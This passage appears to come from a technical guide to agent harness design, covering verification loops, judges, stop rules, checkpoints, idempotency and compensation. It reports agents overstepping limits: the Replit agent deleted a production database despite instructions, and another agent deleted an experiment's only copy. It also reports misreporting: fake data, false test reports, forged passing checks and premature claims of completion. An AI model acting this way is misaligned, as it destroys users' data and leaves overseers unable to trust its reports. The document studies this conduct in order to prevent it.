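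All the tools in this test were simulated, and each either always worked or always failed. Real tools often fail only some of the time, so switching after a single failure would be too hasty for many of them.

### When the interface changes

An update can break a tool for every model at once. In *Windows: Terminal commands fail*, another Antigravity user reports that after an update, the software added a macOS-only command to everything the agent ran on Windows. Every terminal command then failed immediately, whichever model the user chose. Retrying can't fix a fault like this, so someone has to return to the old version or repair the new one.

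Many agents, including those in ComplexMCP, reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to language models. Since its June 2025 version, MCP has let a tool declare the format of its results, so the harness can check each reply against that format. A server can also notify the harness when its list of tools changes. Neither feature detects a change of meaning, such as a "price" field that no longer includes taxes.

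### A procedure for using tools

These steps cover all four cases:

1. **Fix the version of each tool.** If another company runs the tool and can change it at any time, store its description and formats and compare them with the current ones at the start of each run. If they differ, block payments and other changes through that tool until it passes a test.
2. **Check inputs and outputs in ordinary code.** Before a call, check dates, currencies and units. Afterwards, check that every required field is present and has a plausible value.
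3. **Return errors that describe the state.** Each error should include what happened, what didn't happen, what is unknown and what the agent can do next.
4. **Read back after each write.** Fetch the changed record before taking any step that depends on it.
5. **Suspend a tool after repeated failures.** The harness should block further calls and name a permitted alternative.
6. **Retest the tool later** with a harmless call.

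A useful error for a payment that timed out would be "No reply after 60 seconds. The payment may have gone through. Check the card record before sending another." With only "network error", the model has to guess whether the payment went through and whether to send another.

Reading back a change takes at least one extra call. Some services take a few seconds to show a change, so if it is missing, the harness should wait and read again before it treats the write as failed. The harness has to read from the service itself, not from its own record, and should check more than the expected change. If Gemini 3 Flash had fetched the complete list of bookings after paying, it could have found the wrong passenger's name and any other booking it had paid for.

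### When to suspend and retest a tool

Suppose a healthy tool fails on a fraction p of its calls, and each failure is independent of the others. If the harness suspends the tool after k failures in a row, the average number of calls before it does so by mistake is

N = (p^(−k) − 1) / (1 − p)

With p at 5%, this is 20 calls for a limit of one failure, 420 for two and about 8,400 for three. A limit of three rarely suspends a healthy tool but stops a completely broken one after three calls. A tool that fails half the time takes longer to suspend, 14 calls on average. The harness can also suspend any tool that fails at least five of its last 20 calls. A healthy tool fails that often in about 0.3% of sets of 20 calls, and a tool that fails half the time does so in more than 99%.

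The harness should count only a tool's own failures against it. *Incident Report*, a user's post about Gemini CLI, describes an agent that kept calling a tool without the required file path. The tool returned an explicit error each time, and the agent acknowledged the mistake, planned a correction and sent the same faulty call again. The tool is working properly in such cases, so the harness should stop the agent. A refusal to sell a ticket above the price limit shouldn't count as a failure either, because it is a correct reply.

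Before the agent switches to another tool for a payment or booking, the harness must confirm that the first attempt had no effect, because otherwise the customer could end up with two flights.

A suspended tool needs a scheduled retest, just as a stored record about an avoided action does. In Ye's test, group A worked again after a period of failure, so a permanent ban would have excluded the only working tools. One simple schedule waits one minute before the first retest and doubles the wait after each failure. An eight-hour outage then takes nine retests, compared with about 480 at one per minute. However, the harness may discover the recovery late, at worst by about the length of the outage.

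### The renamed fare field

Suppose the harness requests the fare at noon, and the airline's reply contains a "base_price" of 90 euros and "taxes" of 22. The total of 112 euros is above the customer's limit of 100. A harness that treats the missing "price" field as zero would approve the payment. If the harness instead passes the raw reply to the model, the model may add the two numbers, or it may mistake 90 euros for the full price.

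A harness that checks outputs stops before the payment and reports: "No payment sent. Booking unchanged. The fare reply has no 'price' field." It should suspend the fare tool without waiting for three failures, since every later reply will probably have the same format. If the task contract allows it, the agent can get the fare from the partner's service, which still returns a total including taxes. Meanwhile, a developer changes the harness to add "taxes" to "base_price", tests the change on a booking with a known total and puts the tool back into use.

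The check would miss a change in which the field is still called "price" but no longer includes taxes. The reply would contain 90 euros in the expected format, so the agent would pay. A daily test on a booking with a known total could reveal the change beforehand. Better still, if the airline's service accepts conditional writes, the harness can cap the payment at 100 euros. Reading the card record afterwards would reveal the 112-euro charge, but the customer would then need a refund.

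## Checking the agent's work against the environment

Reading a record back shows whether one tool call worked. The harness must also check whether the whole task is complete, and the agent's own report of this is often wrong. The harness therefore needs a way to compare the environment with the task contract, and rules for what to do when they differ.

### The evaluation loop

The check works as a loop inside the run:

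1. The agent carries out a step, or a group of steps that belong together.
2. The harness collects evidence by reading the affected records from the services that hold them.
3. A checker compares the evidence with each part of the contract.
4. The harness accepts the work, has the agent repair it, stops the run or asks a person.

In the flight example, the decision could depend on the evidence like this:

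| What the harness finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| The booking is on 14 May, the old flight is gone, and the card shows one charge of 80 euros | Accept |
| The card shows the charge, but the booking is still on 13 May | Repair: find out whether the change is pending, then complete it without a second payment |
| The customer has written that she wants her old flight, and nothing has changed yet | Stop |
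| The total is now 112 euros, and the agent has not paid | Ask the customer |
| The airline's service does not respond | Read again later, and hand over to staff if the budget runs out |

The last row needs its own rule because a check that times out leaves the result unknown. A harness that treats "no error found" as a pass would accept the work without evidence.

### The Replit database deletion

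In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted data from the live database of Jason Lemkin, a customer who was building an app with the agent and posting about it online. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Press reports combine statements by Replit, Lemkin and the agent.

| Source | Statements |
|---|---|
| Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive | The agent deleted data from the production database while working in development. Replit keeps backups that users can restore with one click. The agent lacked access to the right internal documentation. |
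| Lemkin | He had told the agent to change nothing without permission. It produced fake data and false reports about a unit test. It told him that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. |
| The agent's messages | It had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It had "panicked" after some database queries returned nothing. |

NDTV quotes Masad's post of 20 July, and TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* adds his remark about the documentation. Lemkin's posts appear in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), and the agent's messages appear in Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*. In the posts these outlets quote, Masad neither confirms nor denies the false test reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* also treats them as reported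 rather than established.

The missing documentation may explain the agent's claim about the rollback. Without that documentation, the agent had no basis for saying whether a rollback would work, but it gave a definite answer anyway. According to SaaStr, that answer nearly prevented the data's recovery.

The agent's confession is no more reliable as evidence than its earlier reports. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent was wrong when it said it had deleted the database, and that he should have challenged it. Masad confirmed that the agent deleted data, so Lemkin probably meant that the data was still recoverable. The explanation that the agent "panicked" is also just text the model generated when Lemkin asked what had happened.

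Someone could have checked each of the agent's claims directly by running the unit test, querying the database and trying the rollback. Counting the database records wouldn't have been enough, because the count would include any invented ones, and Lemkin also reported that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. The database check should compare a sample of records with a copy that the agent can't edit.

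Replit has since separated the databases. Replit's current documentation says that the agent's sessions use a development database and that published apps use another.

### What each checker can see

A harness can check an agent's work using the agent itself, a second model, a program or an end-state check. These methods differ mainly in the evidence they can use.

| Checker | What it can see | What it can miss |
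|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Everything in its context, and whatever it looks up with its tools | Errors that follow from a false statement in its context |
| A second model (a judge) | Whatever the harness supplies, such as the contract, the log or access to tools | Changes since the log entry, and anything the agent's summary left out |
| A program or test | The values and behaviour that its developer chose to test | Requirements nobody turned into a test |
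| An end-state check | What the environment contains now | Harm outside the records it reads, and requirements that leave no record |

The categories overlap, because an end-state check is usually a program and a judge with tools can read the environment. For the flight, a program can compare the charge with 100 euros, and an end-state check can confirm that the airline has moved the booking. Only a judge or a person can assess whether the agent's message to the customer was clear.

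A successful end state can also hide damage elsewhere. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. The agent deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved because the project worked.

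An audit of 2,518 runs found 65 unsafe actions. None were necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. A scan of the logs for suspicious keywords missed 77% of the unsafe actions. An end-state check should therefore cover what must stay the same, as ComplexMCP's does, and a judge should also read the log for actions the check doesn't cover.

A check can also appear to pass when the agent hasn't done the task. Rahman and colleagues found agents that wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check, most often in open-ended scientific tasks with no automatic check to catch them. The harness should keep its tests where the agent can't edit them, and run them itself instead of relying on the agent's report.

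### How well agents correct themselves

Early research suggested that asking a model to review its own answers made them less accurate overall. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89% after two. When the experimenters used the correct answers to decide when to stop, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The model could fix some of its mistakes, but it could not tell which of its answers were already right.

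Those models had no outside evidence. An agent can run a command and see what happens, and this seems to matter more than how carefully it reviews its own reasoning. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, people marked the first mistake, and language models judged whether the agent later acknowledged it. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. Across all runs that contained a mistake, the agent went on to solve the task in 30.5%.

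Agents working on software overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, while agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the software agents' higher success rate to tests and error messages, which catch errors the agent's reasoning misses and confirm that a fix has worked. The tasks also differed in other ways, and the researchers call these comparisons directional because the samples were small.

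In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured self-checking more directly. They took ten agents and found the point in each run where the agent first had a complete solution. They then replayed the commands up to that point in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to see whether the solution was right when the agent began checking it.

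| Question | Average over ten agents |
|---|---|
| How often did the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.5% |
| How many wrong solutions did its check detect? | 61% |
| When the check reported an error, how often was the solution really wrong? | 93% |
| When the check found no error, how often was the solution right? | 52% |
| How many of the detected errors did the agent repair? | 49% |

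These agents nearly always checked their work, so telling them to do so would achieve little. One agent wrote a script that waits for a database to start, then checked it and found that it mistook the database's address for its name. The agent replaced the faulty part and tested the script again. Checks and repairs like this raised average accuracy by 25 percentage points between the first complete solution and the end of the run, so stopping at the first solution would have made the results much less accurate.

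In these tests, a pass was weak evidence that a solution was correct, largely because most of the first solutions were wrong. The published rates imply that only about a third were right. If 80% had been, about 90% of the solutions that passed the same checks would have been correct. A company therefore has to know how often its agent gets the company's own tasks wrong before it can judge how reliable a pass is.

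Results for models without tools are also more mixed now than in 2023. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) finds that revision improved results, most consistently on tasks where answers are easy to verify. But in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), repeated rounds of revision spoiled more answers than they corrected.

Companies that can train their own model can also train it to check and repair work. Luo, Wei and colleagues had a stronger model check and repair solutions produced by three smaller models, then trained the smaller models on those checks and repairs. This raised the smaller models' success rates on terminal tasks by 10 to 17 percentage points. Training them on complete runs by the stronger model raised the rates by only 1 to 9 points and made all three models worse on a separate software test.

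### Using a second model as judge

The same model can review the agent's work in a new session. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites research by Tsui, which found that models fail to correct errors in their own output but correct identical errors when they are presented as someone else's. A new session may avoid this problem because the model receives the work as outside text, though *Cross-Context Review* did not measure this effect directly.

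Anthropic's engineers have reported similar problems with long-running agents. According to a summary of their post *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, agents were overconfident when grading their own output, especially in subjective areas such as design. First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents* mentions two runs from the March 2026 post: one produced a program for making retro games in six hours, and the other produced a music editor in four. These examples show what the harness can build but don't measure what share of faults a separate evaluator would catch.

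Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges by giving them the logs of finished runs and asking each to find the first mistake, if there was one. The best judge identified the exact step in 27% of the failed software runs and 32% of the failed terminal runs. Judging whether a run had failed at all was easier, but every model had a strong bias. On the software runs, GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failures and Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only 32%.

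GPT-5.5 caught more failures, but only 61% of the runs it flagged had failed. The test had 306 failed and 294 successful runs, so GPT-5.5 also rejected about 55% of the successful ones. By the same calculation, it rejected 80% of the successful terminal runs. The best F1 score on the terminal runs, which balances missed failures against false alarms, was 88%, but a judge that rejected every run would have scored 86%. A model asked directly whether the goal had been met might do better than one looking for any mistake, and newer models may also judge better.

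### How many wrong runs get through

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs, of which 200 are wrong. A judge catches 80% of the wrong runs and rejects 10% of the right ones. It then accepts 40 wrong runs and 720 right ones, so 40 of the 760 accepted runs, or 5.3%, are wrong. In general, if w is the share of wrong runs, c the share of those that the judge catches, and f the share of right runs that it rejects, then

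P(wrong | accepted) = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The table also applies this formula to the measured rates. The rates come from different kinds of task, so the last column only shows roughly what such checks would achieve if 20% of the runs were wrong.

| Check | Wrong runs caught | Right runs rejected | Share of accepted runs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
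| Claude Opus 4.6 reading software logs | 32% | 17% | 17% |
| Agents checking their own terminal work | 61% | 10% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 reading software logs | 82% | 55% | 9% |
| The judge in the example | 80% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Two such judges, independent of each other | 96% | 19% | 1.2% |

With a second independent judge of the same quality, 8 wrong runs and 648 right ones pass both, so 1.2% of the accepted runs are wrong. But the two judges together reject 152 right runs, which someone has to review or have the agent repeat.

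The 1.2% figure assumes that the judges make errors independently. If the second judge makes the same decisions as the first, the share of wrong runs stays the same. If it misses the same 40 wrong runs but rejects 10% of the right runs that the first accepted, the share rises slightly, to 5.8%. If half of the 40 are undetectable to both judges, the share falls only to 3.6%.

Choosing a judge from a different developer may help, but two judges reading the same log can both accept a false fare in it. Using different evidence probably makes the checks more independent than changing the developer does. For example, one judge could read the log while a program queries the airline and the bank.

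Letting the judges discuss first may also weaken the check. When Huang, Chen and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 debate mathematics problems, accuracy was 83.0% with nine responses, while a simple vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%.

### Removing the false belief

Suppose the booking tool returns "ok", but the end-state check shows the flight still on 13 May, so the agent sends the request again. The second request may move the flight, but the agent has already told the customer that the change is complete and recorded in memory that the first request worked. If the second request also fails, the next context summary may still list the flight as moved.

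This is why a repair has to remove the false belief as well as change the next action. In the Villanova study, no response to an error fully removed the false state behind it. Such errors can lead to more errors. Rahman and colleagues found that after a correct step, the next step was wrong 3% of the time in software tasks and 5% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the rates were 40% and 58%. Some of that difference may be because every step of a hard task is more likely to go wrong. However, the language model that classified the mistakes traced 61% of those in the last third of the runs to earlier mistakes.

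Telling the agent to be more careful is unlikely to remove a false belief. In *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), agents pointed out and rejected a wrong claim more often when it appeared to come from outside than when the same claim appeared in their own reasoning. Telling them to distrust themselves did not help while the claim remained there. The agents often worked out the right answer without rejecting the wrong claim, which would leave it available for later steps.

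A repair could therefore work as follows:

1. The harness reads the current value from its source.
2. It marks the old value as false in the list of facts and in memory, and removes it from the context where possible.
3. It gives the model the correction as a tool result: "The booking is still on 13 May. The earlier reply was wrong."
4. The agent reconsiders every decision that relied on the old value, and corrects any message it sent because of it.
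5. The harness repeats the whole end-state check, because the repair may have broken something that was right.

The list of facts is a better guide for steps 2 and 4 than a judge's opinion of where the run went wrong, because the list shows which decisions used the flight date and judges usually fail to identify the exact step.

### When to stop

Some errors will remain however long the agent works. Luo, Wei and colleagues found that even the best agent at repairs fixed only 76% of the errors it detected, and the worst 24%. Stop rules prevent the agent from repeating a failed repair until the budget runs out:

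- **Finished:** End the run when the end-state check and any required review have passed. Another round of self-review without new evidence could turn a right answer into a wrong one.
- **Same action, same result:** Block a call after it has returned the same error twice with the same inputs. If the agent is waiting for something, let it check a fixed number of times at increasing intervals.
- **No progress:** Count how many conditions in the contract hold. Stop if the number hasn't risen after three attempts, or if the agent keeps switching between the same two states.
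- **Failed repair:** Hand over to a person, with the evidence, after two failed repairs of the same fault.
- **Unsafe to continue:** Stop at once if the check finds a payment that nobody expected.

The exact limits are a matter of judgement. A company can allow more attempts at a task when each one uses few resources and does no harm, such as editing a draft, than when each one involves a payment.

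Agents can also stop too early. A summary of Anthropic's *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* describes later sessions in which the agent saw existing progress and declared an unfinished project complete. When the agent says it has finished, the harness should run the final check. If the check fails, the harness should give the agent the list of unmet conditions and have it continue.

These rules may need updating when the company changes models. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended tasks early as it approached its context limit, so engineers added context resets to the harness. It warns that assumptions about a model's weaknesses can become outdated as models improve. A judge's measured error rates can also become outdated, so the company should measure them again after changing the agent or the judge.

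### How often to check

Choosing how often to check involves the same trade-off as choosing how often to reconsider a plan, except that a check can miss a mistake. Suppose a check costs as much as k ordinary steps, the agent makes a new mistake with probability q at each step, and each check detects a mistake with probability d. If the harness checks every n steps, the first check comes on average n/2 steps after a mistake. Each check that misses it adds another n steps, and on average (1 − d)/d checks miss it. The wasted work per mistake is therefore n(1/d − 1/2) steps. Adding the cost of the checks gives a total cost per step of

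k/n + qn(1/d − 1/2)

which is smallest when

n = √(k / [q(1/d − 1/2)])

The rates of new mistakes from Rahman and colleagues, 3% for software tasks and 5.3% for terminal tasks, can serve as rough values for q. If a check takes two steps and detects 60% of mistakes, the harness should check about every 8 steps for software tasks and every 6 for terminal tasks. If the check detected every mistake, checking every 12 steps would be enough for software tasks. After a failed check, the harness should check every step until the repair passes, since one mistake often leads to another.

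The formula assumes that a mistake missed by one check is just as likely to be caught by the next. If the checker can't detect that kind of mistake, more frequent checks won't help. More checks also produce more false alarms. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct work and its errors are independent, ten checks would raise at least one false alarm in 65% of faultless runs. It makes sense to use quick, exact tests during the run and save the judge for the end or for decisions that no program can test.

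This formula, like the one for reconsidering plans, counts only wasted work, so payments, deletions and messages still need their own checks. The flight task is short enough to need only three checks: one on the fare and approval just before payment, one on the booking and card record afterwards, and one on the confirmation before it goes to the customer.

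## Saving progress, undoing actions and resuming after a failure

When a check shows that a run has gone wrong, or a crash stops a run, the harness may need to continue from an earlier state. A checkpoint is a saved state of this kind, and returning to one is a rollback. A rollback works well for files and memory, but it doesn't reverse a card payment.

### What a checkpoint can hold

| Part | What restoring it does | What can go wrong |
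|---|---|---|
| Context | The model continues from the same text as before | Fares, seats and approvals in that text may have changed since |
| Memory | Removes entries written after the checkpoint | Useful lessons disappear too, unless the harness stores them separately |
| Files | Reverts edits, brings back deleted files and removes new ones | The harness restores only the folders it tracks |
| Running processes | Returns programs such as a test server to an earlier point in their work | Their connections to other systems may no longer work |
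| Log of external effects | Nothing, because the harness should always keep the newest version | If the harness rolls the log back as well, it loses the record of the payment |

Rollbacks can leave gaps that are easy to overlook. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's context and files together. Its rollbacks don't undo network requests or calls to outside services. Even inside the agent's own folder, they leave files containing secrets as they are and don't restore empty folders or most file permissions. If the folder is itself a code repository, its version history also stays as the agent left it, so after a rollback the files and the history may come from different points in time.

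Replit's *Data recovery* describes separate recovery paths for development and production data. A user can return the development database to any checkpoint the agent created, but has to select "Database" among the rollback options. The production database has its own restore function, which goes back up to 7 or 28 days depending on the plan. Code and data are restored separately, so to return both to the same moment, the user restores the production database, rolls the app back to the matching checkpoint and publishes it again. A production restore presumably also discards whatever real customers entered after the chosen moment, so it is better suited to recovering a deleted table than to correcting one wrong row. None of this helps if the agent can delete the backups along with the database, as happened at the software company PocketOS.

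The formula for how often to reconsider a plan, T = √(2c/r), also gives a rough interval between checkpoints, where c is the time needed to save a checkpoint and r is the crash rate. If saving takes 2 seconds and the harness crashes every 10 hours on average, the formula gives √(2 × 2 × 36,000) ≈ 379 seconds, or a little over 6 minutes. Zhuang and colleagues save far more often, at every model response and tool call, which gives the agent more points to return to. Every external effect needs to be recorded, whatever the interval between checkpoints.

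### A crash just after the payment

At 12:01 the harness saves a checkpoint and asks the payment service to charge the customer's card 80 euros. The service charges the card, but the harness crashes before the reply arrives. If the harness restores only the agent, this happens next:

1. The harness loads the checkpoint from 12:01.
2. The restored context contains the customer's approval and the price, but no payment.
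3. The model requests the payment, as it should given that context.
4. The payment service receives what looks like a new request and charges another 80 euros.

The customer has now paid 160 euros after approving at most 100. To prevent this, the harness writes its intent ("charge 80 euros for the flight change, not yet confirmed") and a new idempotency key to a log outside the checkpoint before making the call. It sends the key with the request and adds the reply to the same log entry. After a restart, the harness reads the log before it runs the model, and queries the payment service about any entry without a reply.

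| When the harness crashes | What it finds after restarting | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before writing the intent | No entry | Continues from the checkpoint |
| After writing the intent, before sending the request | An entry without a reply, and no charge at the payment service | Rechecks the fare and the approval, then sends the request with the same key |
| After the charge, before recording the reply | An entry without a reply, and a charge of 80 euros at the payment service | Records the charge and gives the model the result |
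| After recording the reply | A complete entry | Gives the model the recorded reply without calling the service |

The two middle cases look the same in the harness's log, so the harness can tell them apart only by querying the service. It still needs the key, because the query may find no charge while the original request is still on its way. If the harness then sends a second request with the same key, the service carries out only one of them. But a service may store keys for only a limited time, so after a long outage the harness can't rely on the key alone. If the service offers neither keys nor queries, a person should check the card account before anyone sends the request again.

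The customer might also withdraw her approval while the harness is down, say at 12:05 when the harness doesn't restart until 12:10. If the query then finds no charge, the harness cancels the payment and makes sure the original request can't still go through. If the query finds a charge, the customer has paid for a change she no longer wants, so she needs a refund.

### Why the harness has to store the key

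Calculating each key from the text of the request avoids having to store it, but this is reliable only if the text is the same every time, as it is with ordinary programs. A model may describe the payment as "Flight change to 14 May" before the crash and "Change fee, new departure 14 May" afterwards. The two texts give different keys, so the service charges the card twice. Asking the model to make up a key has the same problem, since it will probably make up a different one after the restart.

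Leaving the description out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem, because the key still changes if the fare has risen from 80 to 85 euros. The opposite mistake can happen when two passengers on the same booking each owe 80 euros. Their requests are identical, so the service ignores the second payment. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?*, prove more generally that a restored call's name and text aren't enough to determine whether it repeats an earlier action or starts a new one. The harness therefore has to record which calls belong to the same action.

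The harness should therefore create the key when it first permits a step of the task contract, and store it with the intent. The example contract allows one charge, so any later payment request in the same run belongs to that step and gets the same key, however the model words it. If the price has changed, the harness has to confirm that the old payment hasn't happened and no longer can, then write a new intent with a new key. Sending the new amount with the old key may cause the service to reject the request or return the old result.

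Agent frameworks, the ready-made software on which developers build harnesses, have mostly not solved this. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists at least 45 problems with the side effects of tool calls across 12 frameworks. In ten of them, the main problem was that an action happened twice, such as a tool call, an e-mail or a charge. In the other two, an undo function left outside data unchanged or reverted another agent's work. None of the 12 guaranteed that each tool call takes effect exactly once. The list is based largely on user reports, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often runs are affected.

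### Choosing a response

Once the harness has established what actually happened, it can choose among five responses.

| Response | Safe when | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The fault is probably temporary, and the call is harmless to repeat or carries the stored key | A fare search times out |
| Replan | The current state is known, and the new route is within the task contract | The airline's website is down, but a partner can make the change |
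| Roll back | The checkpoint covers everything that needs undoing, and nobody else has changed it since | The agent has put the wrong date throughout a draft itinerary |
| Compensate | The effect definitely happened, a suitable counteraction exists and the agent is allowed to take it | The card has been charged, but the new flight is full |
| Escalate to a person | The state remains unknown, or the remedy needs authority the agent lacks | The payment service can't say whether it charged the card |

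Every option except escalation depends on knowing the current state. A refund for a payment that never happened gives money away, and a rollback of a shared file can destroy a colleague's work. Escalation is the safest choice when the state is unknown, but waiting also has risks. A seat reservation may expire while staff take two hours to respond, so the harness should include any deadline in its message to them.

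### Compensating for what cannot be undone

Compensation has a long history in database research. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, trace the use of compensation for long-running work to *Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem. For the flight, each step could have a compensating action:

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve seat 14C | Release the seat | Another passenger may have chosen a worse seat in the meantime |
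| Charge 80 euros | Refund 80 euros | The money may take days to arrive |
| Move the booking | Move it back | The old flight may be full or cost more |
| Send a confirmation | Send a correction | The customer may already have cancelled a hotel |

If the booking change fails after the payment, the harness works backwards, refunding the 80 euros and then releasing the seat. The steps that are hardest to compensate are best placed as late as possible. The confirmation should come last, after the end-state check, because a message can be corrected but not taken back once the customer has read it.

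A refund can also fail halfway, so it needs its own intent and idempotency key. It also needs permission. The contract drawn up at noon allows one charge and no refunds, so an agent that finds an unwanted payment at 12:10 has to hand the case to staff. A company that wants the agent to give refunds should allow them in advance, but only to reverse a charge from the same run.

### Holding effects back until the end

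Compensation is unnecessary if the harness catches a mistake before the action takes effect. Chen and colleagues' system, Cordon, delays all effects until it has checked the whole task. It applies the agent's file edits to a separate copy, where the agent can see them. Payments, messages and other external actions wait in an outbox, each with an idempotency key. At the end of the task, Cordon checks the edits and waiting actions together, then releases or discards them all.

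Chen and colleagues write the condition for releasing a task T as

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Here Cₜ is the set of constraints at time t, when Cordon decides. It covers what the user wants, what the agent is authorised to do and what the rules allow. E is the set of external effects, which must all still be waiting, and W and D are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to undo. Because the condition uses the constraints at the moment of release, a customer who withdraws at 12:05 can still stop a payment that has been in the outbox since 12:01.

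If Cordon itself crashes, its response depends on how far the task had got:

- If no command had started, it cancels the task.
- If some commands had run, it asks for manual review, because it can't prove how far they got.
- If it was checking the task, it checks again.
- If it was about to save the local changes, it compares them with a list it made beforehand, then finishes the job or rolls back.
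- If it had already sent an external request, it doesn't send it again without evidence that the first attempt failed to complete.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that they built to contain a harmful effect. In one, a clean-up command would have deleted a large number of files inside a folder the agent was allowed to use. A check on that call alone could have let it through, but Cordon held the deletions back and discarded them because there were too many. Without protection, the agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45 workflows. Checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. Cordon would probably do less well on unfamiliar problems, because Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for. The existing defences were also tested only in simplified form.

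A smaller test measured how well Cordon undid local changes, using five scripted failures with three trials each. Standard restore commands in the version-control program Git left a median of 73 differences in the files, and the agent could not continue its work in any of the 15 trials. A more thorough Git clean-up allowed it to continue in 12, but failed when file permissions had changed. Cordon succeeded in all 15, and the rollback itself took about 4 milliseconds. Cordon slowed tasks mainly because they had to wait for approvals. When people approved everything, the average task took 31 seconds, compared with 26 without Cordon.

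Cordon covers only tools whose calls and effects it can observe. Delaying actions also creates problems for a task like the flight change. The fare can change while the payment waits in the outbox, so the harness must check the fare again just before releasing the payment. The agent also can't use the reply to an action that hasn't happened yet, so if the airline issues a new booking number only after payment, the agent can't include that number in the confirmation. The harness could split the task in two, releasing the payment and booking change first, then the message after the end-state check.

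### Rewinding the agent and its files together

Some mistakes become visible only after many steps, when the agent has built more work on top of them. AgentRewind lets an agent return to a point before the mistake:

1. The harness saves the context and files as the agent works.
2. When the agent is stuck, it asks for a list of up to 80 earlier points and selects one.
3. It writes a note about what went wrong and what to try instead.
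4. The harness restores the context and files to that point and adds the note to the context.
5. The model continues from there. Results of earlier tool calls come from the log, so the harness doesn't repeat the calls.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent learned the first requirement it had failed, and a run ended after five failures in a row on the same requirement. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4.

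| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Start again from the beginning, with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| AgentRewind without restoring files | 43.9% |
| AgentRewind without restoring context | 65.9% |
| AgentRewind without the note | 51.2% |

Two of the incomplete versions did worse than not rewinding at all. When the harness restores the context but not the files, the rollback itself leaves the agent working from an outdated description of the files.

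In one run with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, the agent had to repair an image library and then generate a catalogue, leaving six deliberately damaged test files untouched. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that continued from there made new damaged files, but they didn't match the originals. Another agent started again 26 times. Each restart recovered the files but undid the repairs, and the agent never met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, corrected the setting and completed the task.

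Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs in which the agent had continued without rewinding, and restarted each from its final state. With AgentRewind, 30% succeeded, compared with 8% when the agent tried again without it. The gain was smaller on an established test of terminal tasks, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. The 82 tasks probably favour rewinding because many include operations that ordinary tools can't reverse, such as deleting a database column. The agents also received accurate feedback after every submission, which in ordinary use the harness would have to provide by checking the end state.

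### Repeating the plan that failed

The main objection to rollback is that a restored agent may repeat the plan that failed, because the model receives the same text as the first time. In the Villanova study, a restore alone would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs, and AgentRewind did far worse without the note.

Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, published in September, treat the lesson as part of the rollback. They describe a rollback of k steps as

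(sₜ, hₜ, M) → (sₜ₋ₖ, hₜ₋ₖ, M⁺)

The environment s and the context h return to where they were k steps earlier, while what the agent has learned is added to the memory M, giving M⁺. If k = 0, only the memory changes, and if k = t, the agent starts again from the beginning with the updated memory.

A reviewing model examines the run to decide whether to go back. It does this whenever the agent asks, and otherwise every 4 to 8 steps. The interval is 4 + 4(1 − ρ) steps, where ρ is the reviewer's estimate of urgency from 0 to 1, so an urgency of 0.75 means another review after 5 steps. If the reviewer recommends a rollback, a model identifies the part of the run that probably caused the failure. It then selects the latest checkpoint in that part at which the obstacle was absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

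The retained memory contains the goal, facts about the environment, what earlier attempts achieved and why the last one failed. It leaves out descriptions of the current state, because the rollback may have made them false. In one simulated household task, the agent had to put a soap bottle on a toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The rollback returned the spray bottle to its cabinet, and the memory kept the contents of the three cabinets the agent had already searched. The agent then looked on the countertop and found the soap bottle.

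The table shows the percentage of successful runs on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 31.4 | 67.9 | 70.1 |
| Lesson without rollback | 34.0 | 70.5 | 75.6 |
| Rollback without lesson | 35.4 | 69.4 | 74.2 |
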